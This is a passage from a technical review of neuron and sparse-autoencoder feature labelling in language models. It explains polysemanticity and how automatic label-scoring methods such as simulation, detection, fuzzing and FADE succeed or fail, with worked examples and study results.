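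The counts could also follow a neuron in each corpus for unrelated reasons. If so, the expected rate would be the product of the four single-corpus rates, or 0.5%, which is still well below 1.9%. The directions of change are more convincing evidence against this explanation. Tokens that rose in all four corpora or fell in all four account for about 1.6 of the 1.9 percentage points. If the corpora were unrelated, only one in eight of the passing pairs would change in the same direction in all four.

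BERT therefore has some global directions, though most of the relationships between neurons and words didn't hold across all four corpora. The 1.9% may be an underestimate, because a token that appears only 100 times in a corpus averages 20 appearances per group, and random variation could easily disrupt a real but weak trend.

Even the global directions wouldn't make good labels. The tokens that passed most often were the quotation mark (125 neurons) and "can" (120 neurons), followed by words such as "is", "are" and "was". A trend shared by so many neurons doesn't distinguish one from another. A gradual change in the frequency of "can" would also be hard to notice in ten sentences that all mention songs.

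Bolukbasi and colleagues add that a direction may combine several global concepts. If it combined ten, each of the top ten sentences might show a different concept, and a reader would see no pattern even though every concept was real.

### Three kinds of unit that look alike

A researcher who gets different labels from different corpora could be looking at any of three kinds of unit:

- A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, and each corpus brings a different one to the top.
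- A unit with one broad concept responds to something that covers all the labels, and each corpus contains only part of it.
- A unit with no nameable concept has top examples that resemble one another because of the corpus or the geometry of the space.

The unit in the worked example is polysemantic, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, describe a feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 that may represent one broad concept. Neuronpedia's search of 4.7 million tokens gave 45 examples for this feature, most of which showed it firing on the English word "the". The researchers then gave the model nearly every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, with no other text. Of these 255,994 tokens, 22 activated the feature, and none of the 22 appeared in Neuronpedia's examples. They included "InThe", the Italian words "nel" and "nella" (both meaning "in the"), and related forms in French,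 Arabic, Thai and Hebrew.

A label such as "in the, in any language" would cover these tokens, and perhaps the original examples too. Because Neuronpedia's corpus is mostly English, "the" would appear among the top examples. To confirm this, a researcher would have to check that the feature fires on "the" after "in" but not after unrelated words. Otherwise, the feature may be polysemantic, with "the" as a separate concept.

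Liu and colleagues reported a narrower label, Italian words that combine a preposition with an article. It passed both of their automatic checks, since every test text that fitted the label activated the feature and no closely related text outside the label did. Yet "InThe" had an activation of 40, more than twice that of "nella". A label can pass tests built around its own wording and still describe only part of a broad concept.

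### What would tell them apart?

The three kinds of unit should respond differently to new text. A researcher could write texts that fit one corpus's label in the style of another corpus, then measure how strongly each text activates the unit. This avoids a problem with rankings, where a concept that activates the unit strongly can hide one that activates it less.

| Kind of unit | Texts that fit one label, in a new style | Texts that fit no label so far | Labels from further corpora |
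|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic | Activate the unit | Mostly don't activate it | Soon stop being new |
| One broad concept | Activate the unit | Activate it if they fit the broad concept | All fit one description |
| No nameable concept | Often don't activate it | Activate it unpredictably | Keep being new |

The middle column matters most for distinguishing a broad concept from a polysemantic unit. A phrase that covers three known labels is useful only if it also predicts activations on texts that none of the labels describe, since anyone can invent a phrase that fits the known labels. For the Gemma feature, someone who had seen only the English and Italian forms could have predicted the Hebrew ones.

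Other researchers group a unit's activating examples and count the groups. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups text segments by meaning and finds well-separated clusters for individual neurons, which it presents as evidence that the neurons are polysemantic. But these clusters show only that the texts differ. Phrases meaning "in the" might form a separate cluster for each language even if the neuron responded to them all in the same way.

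Examining what caused each activation is more informative. Before the non-linear function, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of earlier units' activations plus a constant, so each weighted activation is the exact contribution of one earlier unit. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) calculate these contributions for a neuron's top examples in image models and group the examples with similar contributions. They would expect three groups for a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans, because different earlier units detect each one. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) also multiplies inputs by weights and groups a neuron's strongly activating texts by the results.

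This method assumes that each concept reaches a neuron through its own set of earlier units. A broad concept could violate this assumption if one set of earlier units recognised "in the" in English and another recognised its Italian equivalent. The method also starts from the neuron's top-activating examples, so it can't find a concept that never appears among them. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset determines which concepts the method can find.

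Clear evidence that a neuron is polysemantic doesn't establish the cause. The layer may have too few neurons for each concept to have its own. But according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, a neuron can also acquire several concepts by chance at the start of training and keep them, even when the layer has enough neurons.

It is hardest to show that a unit has no nameable concept, because the right label may not have occurred to anyone. A search can also fail because it uses the wrong context. Liu and colleagues studied another Gemma feature that no single token activated on its own. When they put "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless".

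If additional corpora kept producing new labels for a neuron as quickly as they did for random directions, that would be good evidence that the neuron, like a random direction, has no nameable concept. The BERT study used only four corpora, which is too few to show whether new labels would eventually stop appearing.

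## How are labels written and scored automatically?

Most automatic methods build on the one that OpenAI published in May 2023. One language model, the explainer, writes a label for a neuron. Another, the simulator, tests the label by using it to predict the neuron's activations.

### OpenAI's method

The OpenAI researchers, Steven Bills and colleagues, labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers of 6,400 feed-forward neurons each. GPT-4 served as both the explainer and the simulator. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure, which goes as follows for each neuron:

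1. Find the five 64-token excerpts from a sample of GPT-2's training data that contain the neuron's highest activations.
2. Show them to the explainer as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation, and ask for a short label.
3. Give the simulator the label and some excerpts that the explainer did not see, and have it predict an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the simulation score.

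Lee and colleagues give the size of the corpus as 60,000 excerpts (3.8 million tokens), while Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000 (3.2 million tokens). In either case, a concept that appears once per million tokens would turn up only three or four times. Atkinson and Feucht say the explainer saw the top 20 excerpts, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives five, as do Lee and colleagues. Both numbers could be right if the researchers collected 20 and kept some for scoring, since the simulator needed top excerpts that the explainer hadn't seen.

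### A worked example

Suppose the explainer labels a neuron "days of the week". The simulator then receives two excerpts, "closed on Monday morning" from the top of the ranking and "we met last spring" from a random place in the corpus.

| | closed | on | Monday | morning | we | met | last | spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation a | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation p | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

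The simulator gets "Monday" right but misses the weak activation on "met" and wrongly expects one on "spring". The score pools the tokens from all excerpts:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā = 1.25 and p̄ = 1.5 are the averages. The sum on top is 65 and the two sums below are 55.5 and 86, so r = 65 / √(55.5 × 86) = 0.94. The choice of excerpts makes a large difference:

| Excerpts scored | r |
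|---|---|
| Top-activating only | 1.00 |
| Random only | −0.33 |
| Both | 0.94 |

One large activation that the simulator predicts correctly outweighs two small mistakes. The random excerpt contains the only evidence that the label is incomplete, yet it hardly lowers the combined score.

The simulator also gets some credit just for telling the two excerpts apart. A predictor that gave every token its excerpt's average real activation would score 0.28 here without distinguishing between tokens within an excerpt. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, made the same calculation for 400 of OpenAI's neurons and got an average of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's actual predictions. This credit can be deserved, because a good label helps a simulator recognise top excerpts, but the score alone doesn't show how much of it comes from finding the right tokens.

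### The corpus enters twice

The corpus supplies both the excerpts the explainer reads to write a label and the excerpts used to test it. OpenAI took both from GPT-2's training data, so neither the label nor the test could reflect text missing from that sample. Similarly, neuron 221's label "song meanings" could score high when tested on other Quora questions, even though it doesn't fit the neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia.

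*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways OpenAI chose the test excerpts. Random-only scoring uses five random excerpts, while top-and-random scoring uses five top-activating excerpts and five random ones.

Scoring on random excerpts alone reflects the corpus as it is, but it tests very little if a unit rarely fires. If a unit fires on one token in 10,000, five excerpts of 64 tokens have a 3% chance of including even one firing. Without a firing, all the real activations are zero and the correlation is undefined. Adding top excerpts guarantees some nonzero activations to predict. Paulo and colleagues say this reduces random variation in the score with little compute, but biases the score towards the strongest activations.

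Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for top-and-random scoring. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple label that covers everything it responds to, so almost any label would score poorly on random text. Its top excerpts are more likely to share one concept, so researchers can use them to test whether the method would work on units with a single meaning, if such units were found. Atkinson and Feucht describe the top-and-random results as the more encouraging of the two.

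### The ablation score

A correlation shows how closely the predictions match the neuron, but not whether the mismatches matter to the model. To test this, the OpenAI researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much its output changed:

ablation score = 1 − E[D(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[D(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's next-token probabilities at each position in text x. m(x, n = s(x)) is the same probabilities when neuron n's activations are replaced with the simulated ones, and m(x, n = μ) is those when they are all replaced with the neuron's average activation μ. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the tokens. E is the average over texts.

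A score of 1 means the model behaves as if it still had the real neuron, and a score of 0 means the simulation is no better than a constant. For example, if the simulated activations changed the output by 0.002 on average and the constant changed it by 0.008, the score would be 1 − 0.002/0.008 = 0.75.

Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, because GPT-4 could in principle have written labels that helped another copy of GPT-4 predict activations but meant little to a human reader.

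### What OpenAI found

OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports an average score of 0.15, with scores falling in later layers. A label that scores 0.8 can account for 64% (0.8²) of the variation in a neuron's activations on the test excerpts, and one that scores 0.15 can account for about 2%.

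OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, which are closest to the input text.

Low scores could mean that the neurons have no simple label or that GPT-4 failed to find one, and there is evidence for both. Human-written labels scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low. GPT-4's labels improved when the researchers asked it for possible counterexamples and had it revise the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Lee and colleagues showed the explainer ordinary text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, instead of an activation value after every token. For randomly chosen neurons, this raised the average score from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

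The OpenAI researchers also searched for directions that would be easier to label than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction to make its real activations match the simulated ones more closely. After repeating these steps, they reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718 in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The search selected for high scores, so the result shows that easily described directions exist but doesn't show that the model uses them.

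OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label could perform very poorly on texts unlike those sampled, because the label only describes a correlation between the text and the neuron's activation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates even among the labels GPT-4 was most confident in.

### Labels as yes-or-no tests

Simulation scoring can fail to detect that a label is too broad. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every activation, so its recall is perfect, but its precision is low because the feature does not fire on most uses of "stop". A simulator given this label would predict activation on every "stop", but it could still score well because a handful of random excerpts will rarely contain the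 word.

Paulo and colleagues, who belong to the same group, proposed treating a label as a classifier that separates activating texts from non-activating ones. An SAE feature is silent on nearly all text, so they argued that predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly. They introduced four scores based on this idea:

- **Detection.** A language model acting as scorer reads the label and some whole texts, and decides which texts activate the feature. It doesn't have to find the exact token.
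- **Fuzzing.** The scorer reads texts in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.
- **Surprisal.** The scorer calculates how much more probable a text becomes when the label precedes it, compared with a fixed irrelevant label. A good label should help more with activating texts than with others.
- **Embedding.** A small model turns the label and the texts into lists of numbers. Activating texts should be more similar to the label than other texts are.

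For surprisal and embedding, the score is the chance that a random activating text ranks above a random non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In their main comparison, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature. They took ten activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test can detect labels that fit only the strongest activations.

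They also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted particular texts, and compared these ratings with the scores. The costs below are for scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each. For every method except embedding, the costs are based on using Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, as the scorer.

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
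| Simulation | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | Not given |
| Embedding | 0.32 | $50 |

Detection and fuzzing can therefore replace simulation at a fraction of the cost, and their scores agree with human judgments nearly as well. They are more useful together because a label that names the right tokens but ignores their context, such as "stop" in the example above, can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

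Non-activating texts can reveal errors of precision, but randomly chosen ones reveal only large errors. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of activating texts and 1% of random non-activating texts. In a test with 100 of each, 90 of the 91 accepted texts activate the feature, which suggests a precision of 99%. But if only one text in 10,000 activates the feature in the whole corpus, fewer than 1% of the texts the scorer would accept there activate it. EleutherAI suggested a harder test, in which the non-activating examples are texts that activate similar features.

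In EleutherAI's early version of fuzzing, the wrongly marked tokens were in activating texts. The scorer, Llama 3 70B, therefore had to reject marks in texts that otherwise fitted the label, and it largely failed to do so.

Paulo and colleagues' fifth score, intervention scoring, measures a feature's effect on the model's output. The model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation changed. A scorer then calculates how much more probable the label is given the changed text:

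S = E[log p(label | changed text)] − E[log p(label | normal text)]

Intervention scoring is useful for features with no clear pattern in their inputs. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 made the model write words connected with reputation, but no simple description fitted the texts that activated it. The researchers compared only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can force the model to repeat a few words, which are easy to describe.

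### Why descriptions fail

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, argue that no single score can show what is wrong with a label, so they use four. For three of these scores, a language model rates whether texts express the concept in the label.

**Clarity** measures how well a unit's activations separate texts that a language model writes to fit the label from random texts in the corpus. If P is the chance that a new text activates the unit more strongly than a random one, clarity is |2P − 1|. It is 0 when P is 1/2, and 1 when every text in one group activates the unit more strongly than every text in the other.

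**Responsiveness** applies the same formula to texts from the corpus. The researchers choose texts from the top and from lower parts of the unit's activation range. The rater marks each text as clearly, partly or not expressing the concept, and the researchers discard those marked "partly".

**Purity** uses the same ratings but penalises strong activations on unrelated texts more heavily. The researchers rank the texts from strongest to weakest activation. At each text that expresses the concept, they calculate the share of texts so far that express it. Purity is the average of these shares.

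**Faithfulness** measures how much the unit affects whether the model's output expresses the concept. The researchers multiply the unit's activation by several factors and record the share of the model's continuations that express the concept for each factor. If R₀ is the share with the unit switched off and R is the highest share across the factors, faithfulness is (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if R is below R₀. For example, an increase from 2% to 20% gives 0.18.

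Responsiveness and purity can differ widely. For example, if only two of 100 texts express the concept and they rank second and fourth by activation, responsiveness is 0.97 because both rank above nearly all the others. But purity is 0.5, because only half of the top two texts and half of the top four express the concept.

In three Gemma 2 features, Puri and colleagues found three different faults:

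- One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". Clarity was low because most sentences about belts don't activate it. Responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that do activate it mention belts.
- Another feature had a label that described its main concept correctly, but the feature also responded to other things. Its purity was low.
- A third had a label that was too broad, which lowered both responsiveness and purity.

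Many SAE features had labels that were close to the right concept but too imprecise to produce texts that activated the features. The problem was worse in larger autoencoders, probably because they divide concepts more finely. Puri and colleagues' own labels had an average clarity of 0.57 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.46 for one with about 65,000.

Some of the poor labels were also due to the labelling method. For the smaller autoencoder, the labels on Neuronpedia had an average clarity of only 0.43. Puri and colleagues' labels scored higher, partly because they had used FADE to refine their instructions to the explainer, but the gap still shows that some poorly labelled features can have better labels. Stronger explainers also raised clarity, from 0.39 with the smallest Llama model they tried to 0.61 with GPT-4o. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 50 raised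 it only from 0.56 to 0.60.

Labels with high simulation scores could still have these faults. Puri and colleagues examined labels that an explainer had written for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers had trained the explainer to achieve high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

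### Which errors each score can reveal

Like other SAE researchers, Puri and colleagues treat the unit as a detector of the concept its label describes, so the "precision" in their purity formula is the label's recall. A unit that often fires on texts unrelated to its label has low purity because the label leaves out much of what activates the unit.

| Score | Texts it uses | Errors of recall | Errors of precision |
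|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, random-only | Random excerpts | Rarely, since few units fire often | Only if the label is very broad |
| Simulation, top-and-random | Top-activating and random excerpts | Mainly among the strongest activations | Only if the label is very broad |
| Detection, surprisal, embedding | Activating texts of all strengths and random non-activating texts | Yes | Only if the label is very broad |
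| Fuzzing | Similar texts with marked tokens | Yes | Also if the label fits the wrong tokens |
| Clarity | Machine-written texts that fit the label, and random texts | No | Yes |
| Responsiveness | Rated corpus texts from high and lower activations | Partly | Partly |
| Purity | The same rated texts | Yes | Partly |
| Intervention, faithfulness | The model's continuations of prompts | No | No |

Clarity is the most direct test of a label's precision because it is the only one of these scores that tests the label on texts written to fit it. The result still depends on what the language model writes. EleutherAI tried a similar test and noted that a model given the label "stop" might write only sentences containing "don't". These would all activate the feature, so the label would pass despite being too broad.

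Clarity also depends less on the corpus than the other FADE scores do, though it still compares the new texts with random ones. Puri and colleagues wrote their labels from one part of the Pile and tested them on another, so the test texts were new but came from the same mixture of sources.

### What researchers use in 2026

OpenAI's method is still available through Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, which keeps the original default instructions but offers newer explainers, such as GPT-4o. Detection and fuzzing are now common scoring methods. EleutherAI maintains delphi, an open-source library for both, and Neuronpedia runs a modified version of delphi's predecessor. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, uses detection.

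Chen compared the settings of these tools, which differ in how they cut the test excerpts:

| Tool | Score | Excerpt length | Position of the highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 features | Fuzzing | 17 tokens | Usually in the middle |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 features | Fuzzing | 127 tokens | Anywhere |
| delphi, default settings | Detection and fuzzing | 32 tokens | Anywhere |
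| SAEBench | Detection | 21 tokens | Usually in the middle |

Excerpt length affects scores even when the labels stay the same. Chen cut examples for 43 GPT-2 features to two lengths and had a commercial model called Jev simulate the activations. The average simulation score was about 0.47 for 17-token excerpts and 0.38 for 64-token ones.

Scores also depend on which model acts as simulator or scorer. On OpenAI's original labels and excerpts for 400 neurons, Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 averaged 0.160. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores for GPT-2 features come from Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google has since retired the Gemini model, so nobody can exactly repeat the tests that used it.

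van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as both explainer and scorer, with GPT-4o mini as an alternative explainer. Their main sample from the Pile had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens. Neuronpedia's corpus for the chat version of Gemma 3 is about 380 times as large.

Scores with the same name may also measure different things. For detection, Paulo and colleagues used activating texts of all strengths, while van der Ben and colleagues used only top-activating ones. A label that fits only the strongest tenth of a feature's activations could get a near-perfect detection score in van der Ben and colleagues' test but would miss about 90 of the 100 activating texts in Paulo and colleagues' test.

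## Does a high score show that a label is right?

A simulation score of at least 0.8 puts a label in the top 1% of those that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of these top labels on new sentences. On average, the neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and the labels fitted only half of the phrases that made the neurons fire.

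### Testing 300 high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 labels with a score of at least 0.8 and picked 300 at random. For each, they built two sets of sentences.

The first set tested precision. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label, then wrote a sentence containing each one. For the label "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful", "crucial" and "neglect". If the label is right, the neuron should fire on all of them.

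The second set tested recall. The researchers searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired, kept the surrounding sentences, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the tokens fitted the label. They also checked the sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and removed the rest.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

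It is high only when both are high. GPT-4's labels averaged 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons averaged 0.00, so GPT-4's labels contain information about their neurons.

Among the 300 labels, which all had original simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with that score. A label that scored 0.95 was therefore no more likely to be accurate than one that scored 0.82. Labels that score 0.8 may still be much better than labels that score 0.1, but the researchers didn't test labels with scores that low.

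The test's activation threshold explains little of the error. The test counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 wrote its labels to explain strong activations, so a weak, meaningless activation would count against a good label. But when the researchers also trained a simple classifier on each neuron's activation, which could set a better threshold than zero, average F1 rose only to 0.60.

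They then gave the classifier several neurons from the same layer, either ones with similar labels or random ones.

| Number of neurons | F1 with similar labels | F1 with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the labels hardly matter. Information about a typical concept seems to be spread so widely across the layer that almost any 16 neurons contain much of it.

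### What the errors looked like

These three labels all had simulation scores of at least 0.8:

| Label | Fits, and the neuron fires | Fits, but the neuron is silent | Doesn't fit, but the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved for" | "Google" or "Facebook" after "on" |
| Four-digit years | 1959, in a sentence about Castro | 2003, in a sentence about re-entry | A sentence about improving a website |
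| Color-related words | "violet" and "pink" | "magenta" | A sentence about opening a bakery |

The first neuron's errors all involve the word "on". It fired for names of internet platforms that came after "on", and the days of the week it missed had no "on" before them. The label doesn't mention "on", probably because days of the week so often follow it in ordinary text.

Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one word, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic" instead of "negligible". The neuron's activations were about as high for the large changes as for the small ones. The neuron may respond to the size of any change, in which case the label describes half of a broader concept. The researchers inspected 100 labels with recall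 errors, and at least six had this problem with opposites.

In most cases, though, the other inputs that made a neuron fire were unrelated to the label but shared a different concept, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other labels.

Some labels are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. For example, the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their tests, so their error rates don't include this problem. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

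### Swapping activations between inputs

A neuron can fire on years without the model using that neuron to work out anything about years. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers copied activations from one input to another. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with "2024":

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
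2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer "2001".

The experiment covered six common concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. About 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total, have labels that mention these concepts. The researchers tested each concept with two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do perfectly, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". For each task, they made 256 pairs of inputs and measured how often a swap produced the expected answer.

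They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in this way, so they swapped groups of neurons. They chose these groups, ranging from 1% to 100% of the neurons, by three methods:

- at random
- by the simulation scores of labels that mention the concept
- by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test inputs

Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it did better than chance but much worse than the third method. In the first layer, swapping only the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely produced 80% of the effect of swapping all of them.

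This test is harder than the first, and a label that fails it may still be right about which inputs activate the neuron. OpenAI had pointed out that its labels describe only what activates a neuron. A neuron that fires on periods, for example, might cause the model to capitalise the next word or help it count sentences. But the third method also used only activations, and it found neurons that mattered. A researcher who wanted to edit how the model handles locations would therefore gain almost nothing from the labels, even though activations can identify useful neurons.

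### How a wrong label can get a perfect score

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with an example. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". If half of the test phrases contain "2001", the label's precision is 0.50.

In OpenAI's top-and-random score, the five top-activating excerpts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The mistake can show up only if "2001" happens to appear in one of the five random excerpts. If a share n of the corpus's excerpts contain it, the chance of this is

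1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, the wrong label can get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

Labels can be much worse than this and still escape. Suppose a unit fires on one excerpt in 10,000, and its label fits every excerpt that activates it along with many that don't:

| Share of excerpts that fit the label | Precision | Chance that five random excerpts expose the error |
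|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.001 | 41% |

In the third row, the unit does not activate on 99 of every 100 excerpts that fit the label, but a sample of five random excerpts has only about a 1 in 20 chance of including one of these mistakes. A researcher would need about 300 random excerpts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The score can also still be high when the simulator makes a mistake on a random excerpt. Suppose each excerpt has 64 tokens, and each top excerpt has one strong activation, which the simulator predicts perfectly. If the simulator also wrongly predicts an equally strong activation on one token in one of the five random excerpts, the simulation score is 0.91. With such mistakes in two random excerpts the score is 0.84, and it falls below 0.8 only with mistakes in three. If the label fits 1% of excerpts, the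 chance of mistakes in three or more is about one in 100,000. Yet across the whole corpus, the correlation between whether an excerpt fits the label and whether it activates the unit would be only 0.10.

The score therefore barely reflects false positives, the inputs that fit a label but don't activate the unit. EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as "biased toward recall" for this reason. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by writing sentences to fit the label instead of relying on existing text to include them. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) reports that automatic labels for SAE features also tend to be too broad, and that texts closely resembling the activating ones reveal this better.

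Huang and colleagues calculated precision by giving equal weight to each phrase that GPT-3.5 listed, whether the phrase is common or rare in real text. Their 0.64 is therefore an average over typical examples of a concept, and precision in an actual corpus could be higher or lower.

### Which measures expose a wrong label?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label, including most of those that earlier studies had used. They started with a correct label and a record of which inputs fit it, then damaged the record in two ways:

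- **Missing labels.** They removed half of the inputs that fit, chosen at random. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
- **Extra labels.** They added random inputs until twice as many fit. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animals" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

A sensible score should fall in both cases. A measure passed only if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every test. Some tests used real units from image and language models, and others used simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

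Only five of the 18 measures passed:

- **Correlation** between the label and the unit's activations, over a representative sample of inputs.
- **Cosine similarity**, which is correlation without first subtracting the averages.
- **F1**, as above.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)**, the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.
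- **Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)**, roughly the average precision as the scorer accepts weaker and weaker matches to the label.

For the imaginary "pets" neuron described earlier, IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". The right label scores highest, which neither recall nor precision can guarantee alone. F1 always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Cosine similarity passed, but in one test, adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations made cosine similarity almost useless for finding the right labels, even though this shift changes nothing important about the unit.

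Recall and top-and-random correlation both failed the extra-labels test. The table gives the fall in score for simulated units when the number of fitting inputs doubled:

| Share of inputs that activate the unit | Correlation, all inputs | Correlation, top-and-random | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.029 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.0027 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 0 |
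| 0.01% | 0.15 | 0.0000 | 0 |

A fall of 0.15 on this scale means the correlation drops from 1 to about 0.71, so the full-range version clearly detects the damage however rarely the unit fires. The top-and-random version detects it for units that fire on half of all inputs but barely changes for units that fire on 1%, and SAE features usually fire much less often than that.

The top-and-random samples here had 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, five times as many as OpenAI's. If a unit fires on 1% of inputs, a label broadened to cover twice as many inputs will wrongly fit about another 1%. A sample of 25 random inputs will then contain an average of only 0.25 mistakes. Broadening the label never lowers recall, because recall is calculated only from inputs that activate the unit.

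Real units gave similar results. The units tested were in the final layer of GPT-2 XL, and each predicts one of the 500 most common tokens, so the correct label was already known. When extra labels were added, full-range correlation fell for 100% of units, but the top-and-random version fell for only 51%, about what chance would give. When labels were missing, full-range correlation fell for 99% of units and the top-and-random version for only 75%.

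Random extra inputs are an artificial kind of error, so the researchers also replaced the correct labels of 1,000 image-classifier units with real broader categories. The top-and-random score fell for 70% of units, which is better than the 47% for random extras but still a failure. Recall again never fell, and full-range correlation fell for more than 99% of units.

A second experiment tested whether each measure could pick out the correct label from a list of candidates. The results below are for an image classifier. A result of 1 means that the measure scored every correct pairing of unit and label higher than every incorrect one. The researchers first used 1,000 narrow categories, then added 400 broader ones and units for them.

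| Measure | Narrow categories only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

All four measures looked nearly perfect when no candidate label was too broad. Recall fell sharply once broader candidates were added, because a broader category also fits every input that activates the unit. An explainer that writes its own labels can always choose a broader one, so the right-hand column better matches that case.

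Other popular measures failed too. Precision failed the missing-labels test, and accuracy, the share of inputs on which the label and unit agree, failed both tests because nearly all inputs neither fit the label nor activate the unit. Bricken and colleagues had scored SAE features with rank correlation on top-and-random samples. Across ten sets of units with known labels, this measure's average score for picking the right label was 0.34, compared with 0.88 for ordinary full-range correlation.

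A measure needs to pass both tests, but passing them doesn't make it good. The results on picking correct labels also come mostly from output units, which may differ from hidden units. But the problem with rare units is mathematical, so it should apply to any kind of unit.

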